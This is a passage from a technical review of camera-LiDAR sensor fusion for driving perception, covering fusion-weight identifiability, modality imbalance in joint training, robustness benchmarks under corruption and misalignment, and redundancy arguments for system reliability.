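In the speech system, an engineer could read the video weight and change it. A learned fusion module gets its weights from training, and Kim and Ghosh show that clean data may not determine them. In their model, each of two sources carries some information of its own, and both carry a shared component. They suggest thinking of colour as the camera's own information (z₁), depth as the LiDAR's (z₂), and the features that mark something as an object as the shared component (z₃). The quantity to predict is

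y = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃

The first source delivers z₁ and z₃, and the second delivers z₂ and its own copy of z₃. The fusion model is a weighted sum:

f = (c₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (c₂z₂ + g₂z₃)

On clean data the two copies of z₃ are identical, so the model makes no errors if g₁ + g₂ = c₃. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this condition.

Suppose the coefficients are 1, 1 and 10, and the true values are z₁ = 2, z₂ = 3 and z₃ = 4, so that y = 45. A model that splits the shared weight of 10 into 1 for the first source and 9 for the second predicts (2 + 4) + (3 + 36) = 45. A model that splits it into 5 and 5 also predicts (2 + 20) + (3 + 20) = 45. If the second source reports 5 instead of 4 for the shared component z₃, the first model's prediction rises to 54, an error of 9, while the second model's rises to 50, an error of 5. If the first source makes the same mistake instead, the errors are 1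 and 5.

On clean data, these models' predictions depend only on the sum of g₁ and g₂, so no clean test can distinguish them, however large it is. Training on clean data with gradient descent, the standard method, also leaves the difference between g₁ and g₂ unchanged. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and because g₁ and g₂ multiply the same number here, every step changes both by the same amount. If their random starting values are 0 and 8, training ends at 1 and 9.

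Real sensors are slightly noisy even in good weather, so real data does contain some evidence about the weights. But that evidence favours whichever sensor is more precise in good weather. In the earlier distance example, this gave the LiDAR a weight of 0.94 and the camera 0.06, which is even more lopsided than 9 and 1.

A common way to make a model more robust is to add noise to its inputs during training. Kim and Ghosh show that adding noise to all sources at once does not prepare a model as well as possible for a fault in one. Suppose independent noise with variance σ² affects every component that a source delivers. The expected squared error is then

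- σ²(c₁² + g₁²) if only the first source is noisy
- σ²(c₂² + g₂²) if only the second source is noisy
- the sum of the two if both are noisy

The sum is smallest when g₁ and g₂ are equal. The error from the worst single fault is smallest when the two separate errors are as close to equal as possible, which also depends on c₁ and c₂. With coefficients of 1, 1 and 10, a split of 5 and 5 minimizes both the sum and the worst single-fault error. If one source also carries important information of its own, different splits minimize them. The table gives the errors for coefficients of 1, 7 and 10, in units of σ².

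| Shared weights g₁ and g₂ | Only source 1 noisy | Only source 2 noisy | Both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 2 | 130 | 132 |
| 5 and 5 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| 7.4 and 2.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 111.5 |

All three models are perfect on clean data. The model in the middle row, trained with noise on both sources, is a large improvement on the first. But its worst single fault still causes a third more error than that of the last model, which shifts shared weight away from the source that already matters most. Real networks are not linear, and nobody can identify which part of a camera image is "shared". Kim and Ghosh nevertheless found that training against the worst single fault also made a camera-LiDAR detector more robust to noise in one sensor.

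### Joint training neglects the slower channel

In the linear model, the split depends on chance, but in deep networks, training itself can push the weights towards one modality, the literature's term for a kind of input. Most fusion networks use joint training, which updates all the encoders and the fusion module together based on a single measure of error, the loss.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that adding inputs can make a jointly trained network less accurate even when nothing is corrupted. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos. With video frames alone, accuracy was 72.6 per cent. It fell to 71.4 per cent when they added sound, to 71.3 per cent when they added optical flow (a record of how things move between frames), and to 70.0 per cent when they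 added both.

A fused network could match the best single-input network by ignoring its other inputs, but Wang and colleagues observed that training does not produce this result. Their fused network of frames and sound did better than the frames-only network on the training videos but worse on new ones, which means it was overfitting, or learning patterns that occur only in the training set. The sound branch overfitted fastest and the video branch slowest, so no single training schedule suited both. Standard remedies for overfitting helped little, and the best of them was only 0.3 points better than frames alone.

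Wang and colleagues then gave each input its own classifier and loss, and weighted each loss in proportion to G / O². G is how much the classifier improves on held-out data during a stretch of training, and O is how much its overfitting grows. A classifier that improves as much as another but overfits twice as fast gets a quarter of the weight. Accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent, 3.2 points above frames alone, so the added input contained useful information that ordinary joint training had not exploited.

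*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) adds a second explanation. Its greedy learner hypothesis is that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. To measure reliance, Wu and colleagues take a trained network with one branch per input and block the information that a branch receives from the other input. The blocked input's utilisation rate is the share of accuracy that the branch loses. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the network hardly used colour.

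One of their experiments used two copies of the same input. Many of the networks still relied heavily on one copy, but which one varied at random from run to run, much as the starting values decide the split in the linear model. With two different inputs, the networks that relied more on one input consistently favoured the same one.

The shared loss helps to explain this. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) calls the imbalance a structural property of joint training, because the changes to every encoder come from the same loss. By the chain rule, the change to the camera encoder is proportional to

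(∂L / ∂ŷ) · (∂ŷ / ∂θ_C)

where L is the loss, ŷ is the fused output and θ_C stands for the camera encoder's parameters. The first factor is the same for every encoder and depends on how wrong the fused output still is. In a typical classifier, its size for the correct class is one minus the probability that the network gives to that class. If the LiDAR features have already raised this probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01. All else being equal, the camera encoder now changes at a fiftieth of its original rate, although it may have learned very little.

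Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a version of this for a simplified late-fusion network. Under their assumptions about the data, a jointly trained network learns to use only a subset of its inputs, those that happen to correlate best with their encoders' random starting weights. A network trained on any one input alone learns that input well.

A fused network can favour a less informative input. *PDMP* (2026) reports that on CREMA-D, an emotion-recognition dataset, networks usually rely more on sound even though the images are more useful on their own. It argues that a network should rely more on its better input rather than aim for perfect balance. That is sensible for clean data, but if a network depends mostly on its best sensor, its performance also suffers most when that sensor fails.

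The effect can be hard to undo once training has begun. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that the early phase of training affects how well a network combines its sources, even when they are as similar as the two views of a stereo camera. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), blurring the images early in the training of three models that use colour and depth caused damage that longer training did not repair. Several methods try to rebalance training as it proceeds, but *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that most tests of them use audio-visual classification. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) adds that these methods do not correct a model's dependence on one input once the model is in use.

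In driving, the camera is usually the neglected input. *Fusion4CA* (2026) states that most detectors built on a bird's-eye-view grid rely too heavily on LiDAR. *UBD-Bench* (2026) compared the branches of jointly trained models with the same branches trained alone. In the detector CMT, joint training lowered the camera branch's mAP by 25.93 points, while the LiDAR branch's rose only from 61.64 to 61.88. Camera branches got worse in all the tasks the paper covers, but LiDAR branches improved in some models and declined in others.

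An engineer may test a camera detector alone, find it reliable, and then train the same design as part of a fusion model. The camera branch in the car is then a different network from the one tested, and possibly a much weaker one, so the test result may not apply to it. Freezing the tested encoder during fusion training would avoid this problem, but *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* suggests that separately trained parts fail to learn information that is available only from the combined inputs.

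### Below the LiDAR-only baseline

A fair test of whether fusion has become harmful compares a fusion model with a version of itself that never had the second sensor. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for panoptic segmentation, which gives every LiDAR point a class and also assigns points on things like cars and pedestrians to particular objects. The score, panoptic quality (PQ), combines how many segments a model recognises with how accurately it outlines them. The paper tests three existing fusion models and its own, also called UP-Fuse, which estimates how unreliable the camera features are and reduces their influence accordingly.

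| Model | LiDAR-only version (PQ) | Fusion, both sensors working (PQ) | Fusion, camera removed (PQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Without the camera, the three existing models scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below their own LiDAR-only versions, even though the LiDAR data was identical. Mohan and colleagues had retrained all three on examples with missing camera data, the same kind they used to train UP-Fuse. They conclude that such training is not enough without a design that can reduce the influence of unreliable inputs. Three models and one training recipe are weak evidence for such a general claim, and UP-Fuse itself still scored 1.2 points below its LiDAR-only version.

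The other two tests left the camera running. In one, the models were trained on 630 daytime scenes and tested on 15 night scenes, where the images were dark but the LiDAR data was still reliable. The three existing models scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their LiDAR-only versions, while UP-Fuse matched its own. Differences of this size are not very certain, because there were so few night scenes and four object classes were missing from them.

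In the other test, Mohan and colleagues rotated the assumed position of the LiDAR relative to the cameras by up to five degrees. Both sensors still delivered perfect data. At five degrees, three of the fused systems scored lower than they did with LiDAR alone: Panoptic-FusionNet scored 60.5 (12.2 points lower), LCPS 63.7 (9.2 lower) and IAL 71.8 (5.2 lower). UP-Fuse scored 76.3, still slightly above the score of its LiDAR-only version.

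*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) summarizes this and related work and describes such losses as a recurring failure mode. However, the experiments cover only camera faults and misalignment. UP-Fuse does not model severe LiDAR corruption, and it depends on LiDAR depth to place the camera features.

### When fusion helps

With both sensors working, fusion raised the scores of all four models by 3.1 to 6.4 points. The gain comes partly from objects that one sensor misses. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in three driving datasets. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, but only 2.9 per cent of trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where designers usually rely on LiDAR. When Cao and colleagues added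 a map of these patterns to four existing detectors, mAP rose by up to 1.3 points, so the detectors had not fully learned when to rely on each sensor.

Fusion can also help when the data is corrupted. In the comparison in *MambaFusion* (2026), the fused detectors had higher average scores than the single-sensor ones across the corruptions of nuScenes-C. A fused system can still do worse than its best sensor alone, for two reasons that such a comparison can miss. A strong fusion model can lose several points when its camera input is bad and still outscore an unrelated LiDAR-only detector, and an average over many corruptions can hide the few in which fusion does harm.

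The earlier weighted average of two distances, with expected errors of σ_L = 0.5 metres for the LiDAR and σ_C = 2 metres for the camera, shows how far a sensor can degrade before fusion becomes harmful. Suppose the camera's typical error grows to s_C while the weights stay fixed and the two sensors' errors remain independent. The mean squared error of the fused distance is

0.94² × 0.5² + 0.06² × s_C²

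and it stays below the LiDAR's own 0.5² as long as

s_C² < σ_L² + 2σ_C² = 0.25 + 8 = 8.25

With fixed weights, the camera's typical error can therefore grow from 2 metres to about 2.9 before the system would do better without the camera. The LiDAR's typical error can grow from 0.5 metres to about 2.1 before the camera alone would do better. The 5-metre LiDAR fault in the earlier example is more than twice that limit. If the weights followed the sensors' actual errors, fusion would never do worse than the better sensor, as the information inequality implies.

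## How much accuracy do fused detectors lose when one input is corrupted or misaligned?

In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested seven camera-LiDAR systems on corrupted KITTI data. Three of them (EPNet, FConv and CLOCs) detect cars, and two (JMODT and DFMOT) track objects from frame to frame. The other two (TWISE and MDANet) do depth completion, which turns the LiDAR's scattered distance readings into a distance for every pixel of the image. All seven systems date from 2019 to 2022, so their scores are now out of date, but most later benchmarks use the same method of corrupting clean data by a known amount and comparing the scores.

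The tests used eleven types of corruption, each at three strengths. Simulated rain fell at 10, 25 or 50 millimetres per hour, and simulated fog cut visibility to 104, 80 or 51 metres, with the same rainfall rate or visibility applied to both sensors. The table lists the robustness ratios for seven of the eleven types, averaged over the three strengths.

| Corruption | Mean ratio of the seven systems | Lowest and highest |
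|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.29 | 0.05–0.43 |
| Rain | 0.72 | 0.56–0.84 |
| Random noise in the image | 0.74 | 0.49–0.98 |
| Motion blur | 0.79 | 0.54–0.94 |
| Darkness | 0.83 | 0.75–0.88 |
| Random noise in the LiDAR points | 0.88 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Lens distortion | 0.96 | 0.92–0.99 |

Fog did by far the most harm, but its average ratio of 0.29 combines results from three tasks. The detectors had ratios of 0.35 to 0.43, the two trackers 0.26 and 0.41, and the two depth-completion systems 0.05 and 0.14. Gao and colleagues convert depth-completion error from millimetres to a scale from 0 to 1, so those ratios are not strictly comparable with the others. Lens distortion had almost no effect, possibly because it bent only the edges of the images.

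### What a score of zero means

When Gao and colleagues removed the LiDAR signal completely, all seven systems scored zero. The paper calls this a "crash", meaning that the robustness ratio was 0, not that the software stopped running. A detector scores zero when no box overlaps a real car by enough to count, whether it outputs bad boxes or none at all.

Several of these systems predictably fail without LiDAR because of their design. FConv fits its boxes to LiDAR points, CLOCs can only keep boxes that its LiDAR detector has proposed, and a depth-completion system has nothing to complete without LiDAR. The results without the camera are more informative. FConv, CLOCs and DFMOT, which use weak or late fusion, scored zero again, while the four deep-fusion systems kept ratios of 0.13 to 0.58.

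Losing LiDAR still reduces some well-known later detectors to almost zero mAP, but other designs avoid this. In the nuScenes results that Thai and colleagues compile, TransFusion, SparseFusion and UniTR score 0.0 or 0.1 mAP without LiDAR, while UniBEV, MetaBEV, CMT and MoME score between 35.0 and 42.4. The best of these does about as well without LiDAR as BEVFormer, a camera-only detector for which *MambaFusion* lists 41.7 mAP. The detector that *MambaFusion* introduces scores about 50 mAP without LiDAR, which is 67 per cent of its clean score.

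### Losing part of the LiDAR's view

Total loss is rare and easy to notice. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, tested smaller losses. They trained several fused detectors on clean nuScenes data and then narrowed the LiDAR's field of view, leaving all six cameras in working order. These are the results for BEVFusion:

| LiDAR field of view | Share of the full circle | mAP | Share of the clean score |
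|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 100% | 68.5 | 100% |
| 240° | 67% | 40.3 | 59% |
| 180° | 50% | 31.0 | 45% |
| 120° | 33% | 22.0 | 32% |
| 90° | 25% | 16.4 | 24% |

The score fell slightly more than the field of view did. It would have fallen much less if the cameras had taken over where the LiDAR no longer reached, so BEVFusion apparently detects very little without LiDAR data, even when it has a clear image of the same place. This is only a rough inference, because objects are not evenly spread around a car and mAP is not a simple count of them. The loss also varies between designs. With a 120-degree view, CMT keeps 43.9 of its 70.3 points, or 62 per cent, in the figures from Thai and colleagues, while TransFusion keeps 30 per cent.

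Which LiDAR points are lost can matter more than how many. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* reports that removing 60 per cent of the points at random lowered the detector's mAP from 68.5 to 64.0. When Ding and colleagues removed half of the LiDAR's 32 beams, the same type of detector dropped to 56.9, although it had lost fewer points. With a single beam left, it scored 11.3. Random removal usually leaves some points at every height on a car. Removing beams takes away whole rows, so a distant car that only one or two beams reach can lose all its points.

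The occlusion experiments include camera-only and LiDAR-only versions of BEVFusion, so we can check whether the fused detector still does better than the intact sensor would alone. The first two rows of the table come from those experiments. The last two compare fused scores from Ding and colleagues with the same camera-only version.

| Fault | Fused mAP | Intact sensor alone (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
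| Simulated dirt or fog on the camera lenses | 65.7 | 64.7 (LiDAR) |
| 90% of LiDAR points removed at random | 50.1 | 35.6 (camera) |
| LiDAR view reduced to 180° | 31.0 | 35.6 (camera) |
| One LiDAR beam left of 32 | 11.3 | 35.6 (camera) |

The first two rows are evidence for fusion. In the second row, the fused detector also beat a LiDAR-only version given the same damaged data, which scored 34.1, so it was getting useful information from both inputs. The advantage of adding a clean camera grew from 3.8 points with a full point cloud to 16.0 points when only a tenth of the cloud remained. In the last two rows, the working cameras would have done better without the LiDAR.

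The larger comparison in *MambaFusion*, which uses the corruptions of nuScenes-C, shows similar results. BEVFusion does better than the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint under every LiDAR or weather corruption it tests. But under two of them, a reduced field of view and an error in motion compensation, BEVFusion scores about 27, well below the 41.7 that the camera-only detector BEVFormer gets from clean images. Camera faults can also make a fused detector score lower than a single-sensor one. FUTR3D, another fused detector, scores 55.0 with noisy images and perfect LiDAR data, while CenterPoint scores 59.3 from the LiDAR alone. These detectors differ in more than their sensors, so small gaps between them mean little, but those other differences are unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between BEVFusion and BEVFormer.

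### Why the more important sensor differs between designs

BEVFusion loses the most accuracy from LiDAR faults, but many of the systems that Gao and colleagues tested lost more from camera faults. When they removed only part of one signal, six of the seven systems lost more accuracy from missing camera data than from missing LiDAR data.

Where each system gets its candidate objects partly explains the differences. FConv, CLOCs and DFMOT depend on boxes from an image detector. Under the two kinds of blur, their ratios were between 0.54 and 0.76, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 for the four deep-fusion systems. TransFusion, which picks most of its candidates from LiDAR features, is instead weak when the LiDAR input is degraded.

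Ding and colleagues applied six heavy corruptions to the LiDAR data and six to the images, one sensor at a time. The table shows how much of the clean mAP each detector kept on average.

| Detector | LiDAR corrupted | Camera corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| FUTR3D | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| UVTR | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| BEVFusion | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| TransFusion | 88.9% | 94.1% |

FUTR3D and TransFusion score almost the same on clean data, 67.4 and 67.3, so a clean test would not show that they respond differently to corrupted inputs. With heavy snow in the images alone, FUTR3D drops to 43.4 and TransFusion only to 63.0. With heavy motion distortion in the LiDAR data alone, TransFusion does worse, at 53.1 against 57.3. FUTR3D does not rely on LiDAR peaks to choose its candidates, so it probably depends more on image features.

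The choice of faults also affects which sensor looks more important. Heavy simulated fog in the LiDAR data lowers BEVFusion's accuracy by about 5 points, while a narrow field of view lowers it by 52. Gao and colleagues removed camera data by deleting random pixels, which leaves an image full of holes, unlike anything in the training data. Deleting random LiDAR points leaves a thinner cloud with a familiar shape. Removing half the data can therefore do more damage to one input than the other, so a ranking of sensors based on this test may partly reflect how the data was removed.

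In camera-radar systems, the camera dominates more clearly. Zhou and colleagues tested eight kinds of image damage, mostly blur, and three kinds of radar fault. Strong blur reduced the mAP of both object detectors they tested, CRN and RADIANT, by about 25 per cent, while removing 70 per cent of the radar points reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Adding one false radar point for every ten real ones even raised both scores slightly.

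The 25 per cent figure probably understates the harm to the detectors, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, and a nuScenes car has six cameras. At the strongest settings, six of the eight kinds of image damage brought CRN's mAP to between 0.353 and 0.358, and seven of the eight brought RADIANT's to between 0.270 and 0.272. Different kinds of damage would not normally produce such similar scores. They may have done so here because the front image was already useless, and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. If so, the detectors lost most of what they could detect ahead of the car, even with the radar still working, and averaging over all directions made the loss look moderate. Clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests (0.473 and 0.575 for CRN), so only the relative losses are comparable.

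### What an average can hide

Benchmarks usually summarise robustness as an average over many corruptions, 21 in the case of the nuScenes-C results. A detector that lost nothing under 20 of them and everything under the last would keep 20/21 of its clean score on average, a relative corruption error of less than 5 per cent. It would look more robust than any detector in the table below, which combines KITTI-C scores (AP for cars) from Thai and colleagues with nuScenes-C scores (mAP) from *MambaFusion*.

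| Detector | Clean | Corrupted average | RCE | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet (KITTI-C) | 82.7 | 70.4 | 15% | 34.6 (snow) |
| LoGoNet (KITTI-C) | 85.0 | 71.9 | 15% | 14.4 (moving objects) |
| Focals Conv-F (KITTI-C) | 85.9 | 73.7 | 14% | 28.2 (moving objects) |
| RoboFusion-L (KITTI-C) | 88.0 | 81.7 | 7% | 49.3 (moving objects) |
| TransFusion (nuScenes-C) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 11% | 9.0 (motion compensation) |
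| BEVFusion (nuScenes-C) | 68.5 | 61.4 | 10% | 27.2 (lost field of view) |
| MambaFusion (nuScenes-C) | 74.9 | 68.5 | 9% | 46.0 (lost field of view) |

EPNet and LoGoNet have nearly the same average loss, but in their worst cases LoGoNet loses 83 per cent of its score and EPNet 58 per cent. The 2026 detector in the last row has the best clean and corrupted scores among the nuScenes-C entries, yet it loses more than a third of its score when the LiDAR's field of view shrinks. In the older results from Gao and colleagues, TWISE had the highest overall average of the seven systems tested, 0.83, but the lowest ratio in fog, 0.05, so selecting by average would have favoured the system that did worst in fog.

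Averages also depend heavily on which corruptions the researchers include. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-LiDAR detectors under 16 conditions, including the loss of two, four or five cameras, missing LiDAR beams, fog, snow and misalignment. Six of the conditions combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. BEVFusion kept 54.9 per cent of its clean score on average, compared with about 90 per cent on nuScenes-C. The benchmarks use different metrics, and *MSC-Bench* uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and velocity. But most of the gap probably comes from the harsher set of faults in *MSC-Bench*.

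Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of the ranking under corruption. IS-Fusion had the best clean NDS, 74.0, but kept 62.1 per cent of it under corruption, for an average of about 46. CMT started at 72.9 and kept 67.2 per cent, for an average of about 49. For models that build road maps, ranking by the share of accuracy kept gave a different order from ranking by the absolute score. HIMap kept the smallest share of its clean mAP, 50.3 per cent, but it started from 74.3 and so still averaged about 37. MapTR kept the largest share, 55.9 per cent, but averaged only about 35.

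An engineer also cannot safely estimate the damage from combined faults by adding up the effects of single ones. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues found that losing some of the cameras or some of the LiDAR's echoes had little effect alone, but losing both did substantial damage. In their tests of BEVFusion, Ding and colleagues applied the same heavy corruptions to each sensor separately and then to both. The table shows the mAP points lost in each case.

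| Corruption | Camera only | LiDAR only | Sum of the two | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 5.5 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 4.3 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In all three cases, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the single-fault losses. That makes sense when each sensor compensates for the other, because neither can do so when both are degraded. But for TransFusion, the joint loss was smaller than the sum in fog and under motion blur, perhaps because it relies so little on its cameras that degrading them as well changes little. An engineer who has only the single-fault results cannot tell whether their sum will overestimate or underestimate the joint loss.

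### Misalignment: two good sensors and one wrong angle

All the faults so far make the data from some sensor worse. Misalignment need not. Suppose a LiDAR has turned on its mount by 2 degrees, and the software still uses the old calibration. A point 50 metres away lands

50 × tan 2° ≈ 1.75 metres

to the side of its true position, which is about the width of a car. Like the one-degree error in the earlier example, this would not show up in separate tests of the two sensors.

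Gao and colleagues rotated the LiDAR by 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees about each of three axes. The detectors were much more sensitive to rotation about one axis, labeled Y in the paper, than about the other two. The table gives the lowest and highest robustness ratios for rotations about Y.

| Rotation | Three detectors | Two trackers | Two depth-completion systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.41–0.45 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.73–0.77 |
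| 1° | 0.04–0.09 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.16–0.34 |
| 2° | 0–0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's table shows six of the seven systems at zero after a 2-degree rotation about the Y axis, with CLOCs at 0.06, although the text reports only five at zero. Rotations of 2 degrees about the other two axes left ratios of 0.44 to 0.80. Gao and colleagues explain the difference by projecting the points onto an image, where the Y rotation visibly shifts them off their objects.

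Some of the loss may come from the scoring rule rather than from confusion inside the fusion module. If a detector takes its positions from the LiDAR, a rotated LiDAR also rotates the boxes it outputs. A box 1.8 metres wide that is correct except for a sideways shift of d metres overlaps the true box by

IoU = (1.8 − d) / (1.8 + d)

which drops below the required 0.7 when d is more than about 0.32 metres. A rotation of half a degree causes that much shift at 36 metres, and a rotation of 2 degrees causes it at 9 metres. A perfect LiDAR-only detector would therefore also fail to match most cars at 2 degrees. The published ratios do not separate this effect from the harm done by mismatched features. For the planner, a car in the wrong place is a problem in either case, but an engineer who wants to fix it needs to know which of the two to work on.

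*MambaFusion*, a newer experiment, avoids most of this difficulty by leaving the LiDAR fixed and changing the assumed position of the cameras, so boxes based on LiDAR positions can stay where they are. With an error of 0.5 degrees and 5 centimetres, a version of the detector without correction for misalignment fell from 73.2 to 70.8 NDS. With 1 degree and 10 centimetres it fell to 67.9, a loss of 7 per cent, and a module that learns to realign the features reduced the loss. The 2023 detectors lost more than 90 per cent at 1 degree, but this does not show that detectors have improved by that much, because a sideways shift of a third of a metre, which is enough to lose a match on KITTI, passes even the strictest distance limit on nuScenes.

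The tests measure the effect of a given error, but not how often cars in service develop such errors. *MambaFusion* states that sensors drift by 0.5 to 2 degrees over time and that 0.5 degrees is common. Drift of this size is plausible for a car that vibrates and heats up, but the works cited for these figures are from 2013 and 2019, so they may not apply to the mounts and calibration methods of current vehicles.

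Timing errors work in much the same way, since each data stream is correct for the moment the sensor recorded it. Gao and colleagues tested the two trackers with one stream delayed by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A LiDAR delay of 0.3 seconds cut the ratio to about 0.4, while the same camera delay lowered it by only 10 to 20 per cent, probably because the trackers take positions from the LiDAR. If the gap to a car is closing at 10 metres per second, LiDAR data that is 0.3 seconds old puts the car 3 metres too far away. The paper's summary calls 0.3 seconds a small error that can lead to a crash. This overstates the result, because the ratio did not fall to zero and the delay is three full scans for a LiDAR that spins ten times a second.

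Scans from a single sensor can also be misaligned with each other. Detectors on nuScenes usually merge several successive LiDAR scans to get more points, which requires correcting for the car's movement between scans. The motion-compensation corruption in nuScenes-C adds error to that correction, so the merged point cloud is smeared even though each scan is still good. TransFusion drops from 66.4 to 9.0 mAP, and the LiDAR-only CenterPoint drops from 59.3 to 11.0. Both do worse under this corruption than in any of the simulated weather.

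### How realistic are the simulated corruptions?

Gao and colleagues write that real recordings of bad conditions would be ideal but are not feasible to collect and label, so they simulate rain and fog with physical models. To check the simulations, they trained classifiers to distinguish real rain or fog from clear weather and tested them on the simulated scenes. The classifiers classified 98.6 per cent of the simulated fog and 98.0 per cent of the simulated rain as bad weather.

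This is limited evidence that the simulated fog is realistic. The classifier had to choose between fog and clear weather, so the test shows only that simulated fog looks more like real fog than like a clear day. A grey haze of the wrong density might be classified as fog just as easily. For a benchmark, simulated fog should lower a detector's score by as much as real fog does, and a classifier cannot measure that.

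Differences between simulators give some idea of the uncertainty. EPNet has practically the same clean score, 82.7, in Gao and colleagues' benchmark and in the other KITTI-C, by Dong and colleagues, whose results Thai and colleagues list. In the first benchmark, its ratio is 0.71 in rain and 0.35 in fog. In the second, rain is worse, with a ratio of 0.44 against 0.54 in fog. BEVFusion shows a similar reversal on nuScenes data. It scores 54.1 in fog and 62.8 in snow on nuScenes-C, but 58.9 in fog and 56.4 in snow when Ding and colleagues apply heavy weather to both sensors. Different severity levels explain some of this, but if two benchmarks rank the two kinds of weather differently for the same detector, neither one's figure is a good estimate of what will happen on a real road.

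*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* simulates fog and rain crudely, by deleting LiDAR points at random across the whole scene. Real fog removes distant and weak returns first and can add false ones close to the car, so the fused detector's good results with 60 per cent of the points gone may overstate its accuracy in fog. The camera test is more realistic because its dirt patterns come from real soiled lenses, although the blur inside them is artificial.

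Benchmarks also lose some of their value when developers train on the corruptions in them. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* reports an AP of 86.7 for cars in simulated fog and snow, against 62.6 for LoGoNet. However, the detector's developers had pretrained its image model on every corruption type in the benchmark, at all five severity levels. The score is therefore a fair measure of how well the detector handles familiar corruptions, but it is much less informative about corruptions that nobody has simulated.

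Some findings are less sensitive to these problems. *MultiCorrupt*, a 2024 benchmark with ten kinds of degradation, found that robustness depends strongly on the fusion strategy, as Thai and colleagues note, and the other benchmarks show the same even where their numbers conflict. Removing beams, cameras or part of the field of view is also easier to simulate faithfully than weather, because the simulation only has to delete data. A wrong calibration angle is also easier to simulate faithfully than weather.

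None of these benchmarks tests a fused detector on data recorded in real fog or snow. The closest evidence is Mohan and colleagues' test on real night scenes, where fusion worsened performance in three of four models. But darkness affects only the camera, whereas fog also affects the LiDAR, and estimates for fog still rely on simulators that give conflicting results.

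## Do two reliable sensors make one very reliable system?

If a camera channel and a LiDAR channel each miss a hazard once in 10,000 cases, and their misses are independent, then both miss the same hazard once in 100 million cases (10,000 × 10,000). Nobody knows how to make a single channel 10,000 times more reliable, but an engineer can apparently get the same gain by adding a second, ordinary sensor.

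Multiplying the two channels' miss rates is correct only if each channel can report the hazard on its own and a miss in one does not make a miss in the other more likely.

### How redundancy could reduce testing

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, based an argument on this multiplication in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The company's target is at most one accident caused by the car's own errors per billion hours of driving. Checking that directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or about a year of driving by 3.3 million cars. Mobileye proposes building three subsystems separately, each using a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

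The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Mobileye does not assume perfect independence, and allows for some dependence through a constant c:

P(A and B both miss) ≤ c × P(A misses) × P(B misses)

With independent misses, c is 1. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, any given pair misses it together with probability at most cp². Three subsystems form three pairs, so the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to "ghosts", safe situations that the system treats as dangerous, which gives

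P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ with c = 1, each subsystem may fail about once in 77,000 cases. Mobileye concludes that roughly 10⁵ test examples are enough, instead of 10⁹, and that engineers can test each subsystem separately. The argument still works if the subsystems are somewhat dependent, because the number of examples needed grows only with the square root of c. If c is 100, the tests need ten times as many examples, which is still far fewer than a billion.

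*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues for two subsystems, each able to keep the car driving safely if the other is temporarily unavailable. It contrasts this with the usual practice of combining camera, radar and LiDAR in a single sensing system, where the fields of view overlap but the subsystems are not independent. Most of the deep-fusion detectors in the benchmarks combine sensors in this way. A BEVFusion detector that scores zero without LiDAR, even with all six cameras working, does not have the two independent channels that the multiplication requires.

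### Why hard conditions break the multiplication

Even fully separate channels may fail together, because some situations are hard for both. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, works out the consequences for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer compares the results. The model also applies to sensing channels.

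Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel fails in condition x, where x covers everything that makes a case easy or hard. Suppose that two channels have the same θ and that, within any one condition, they fail independently. In condition x, both then fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all conditions gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

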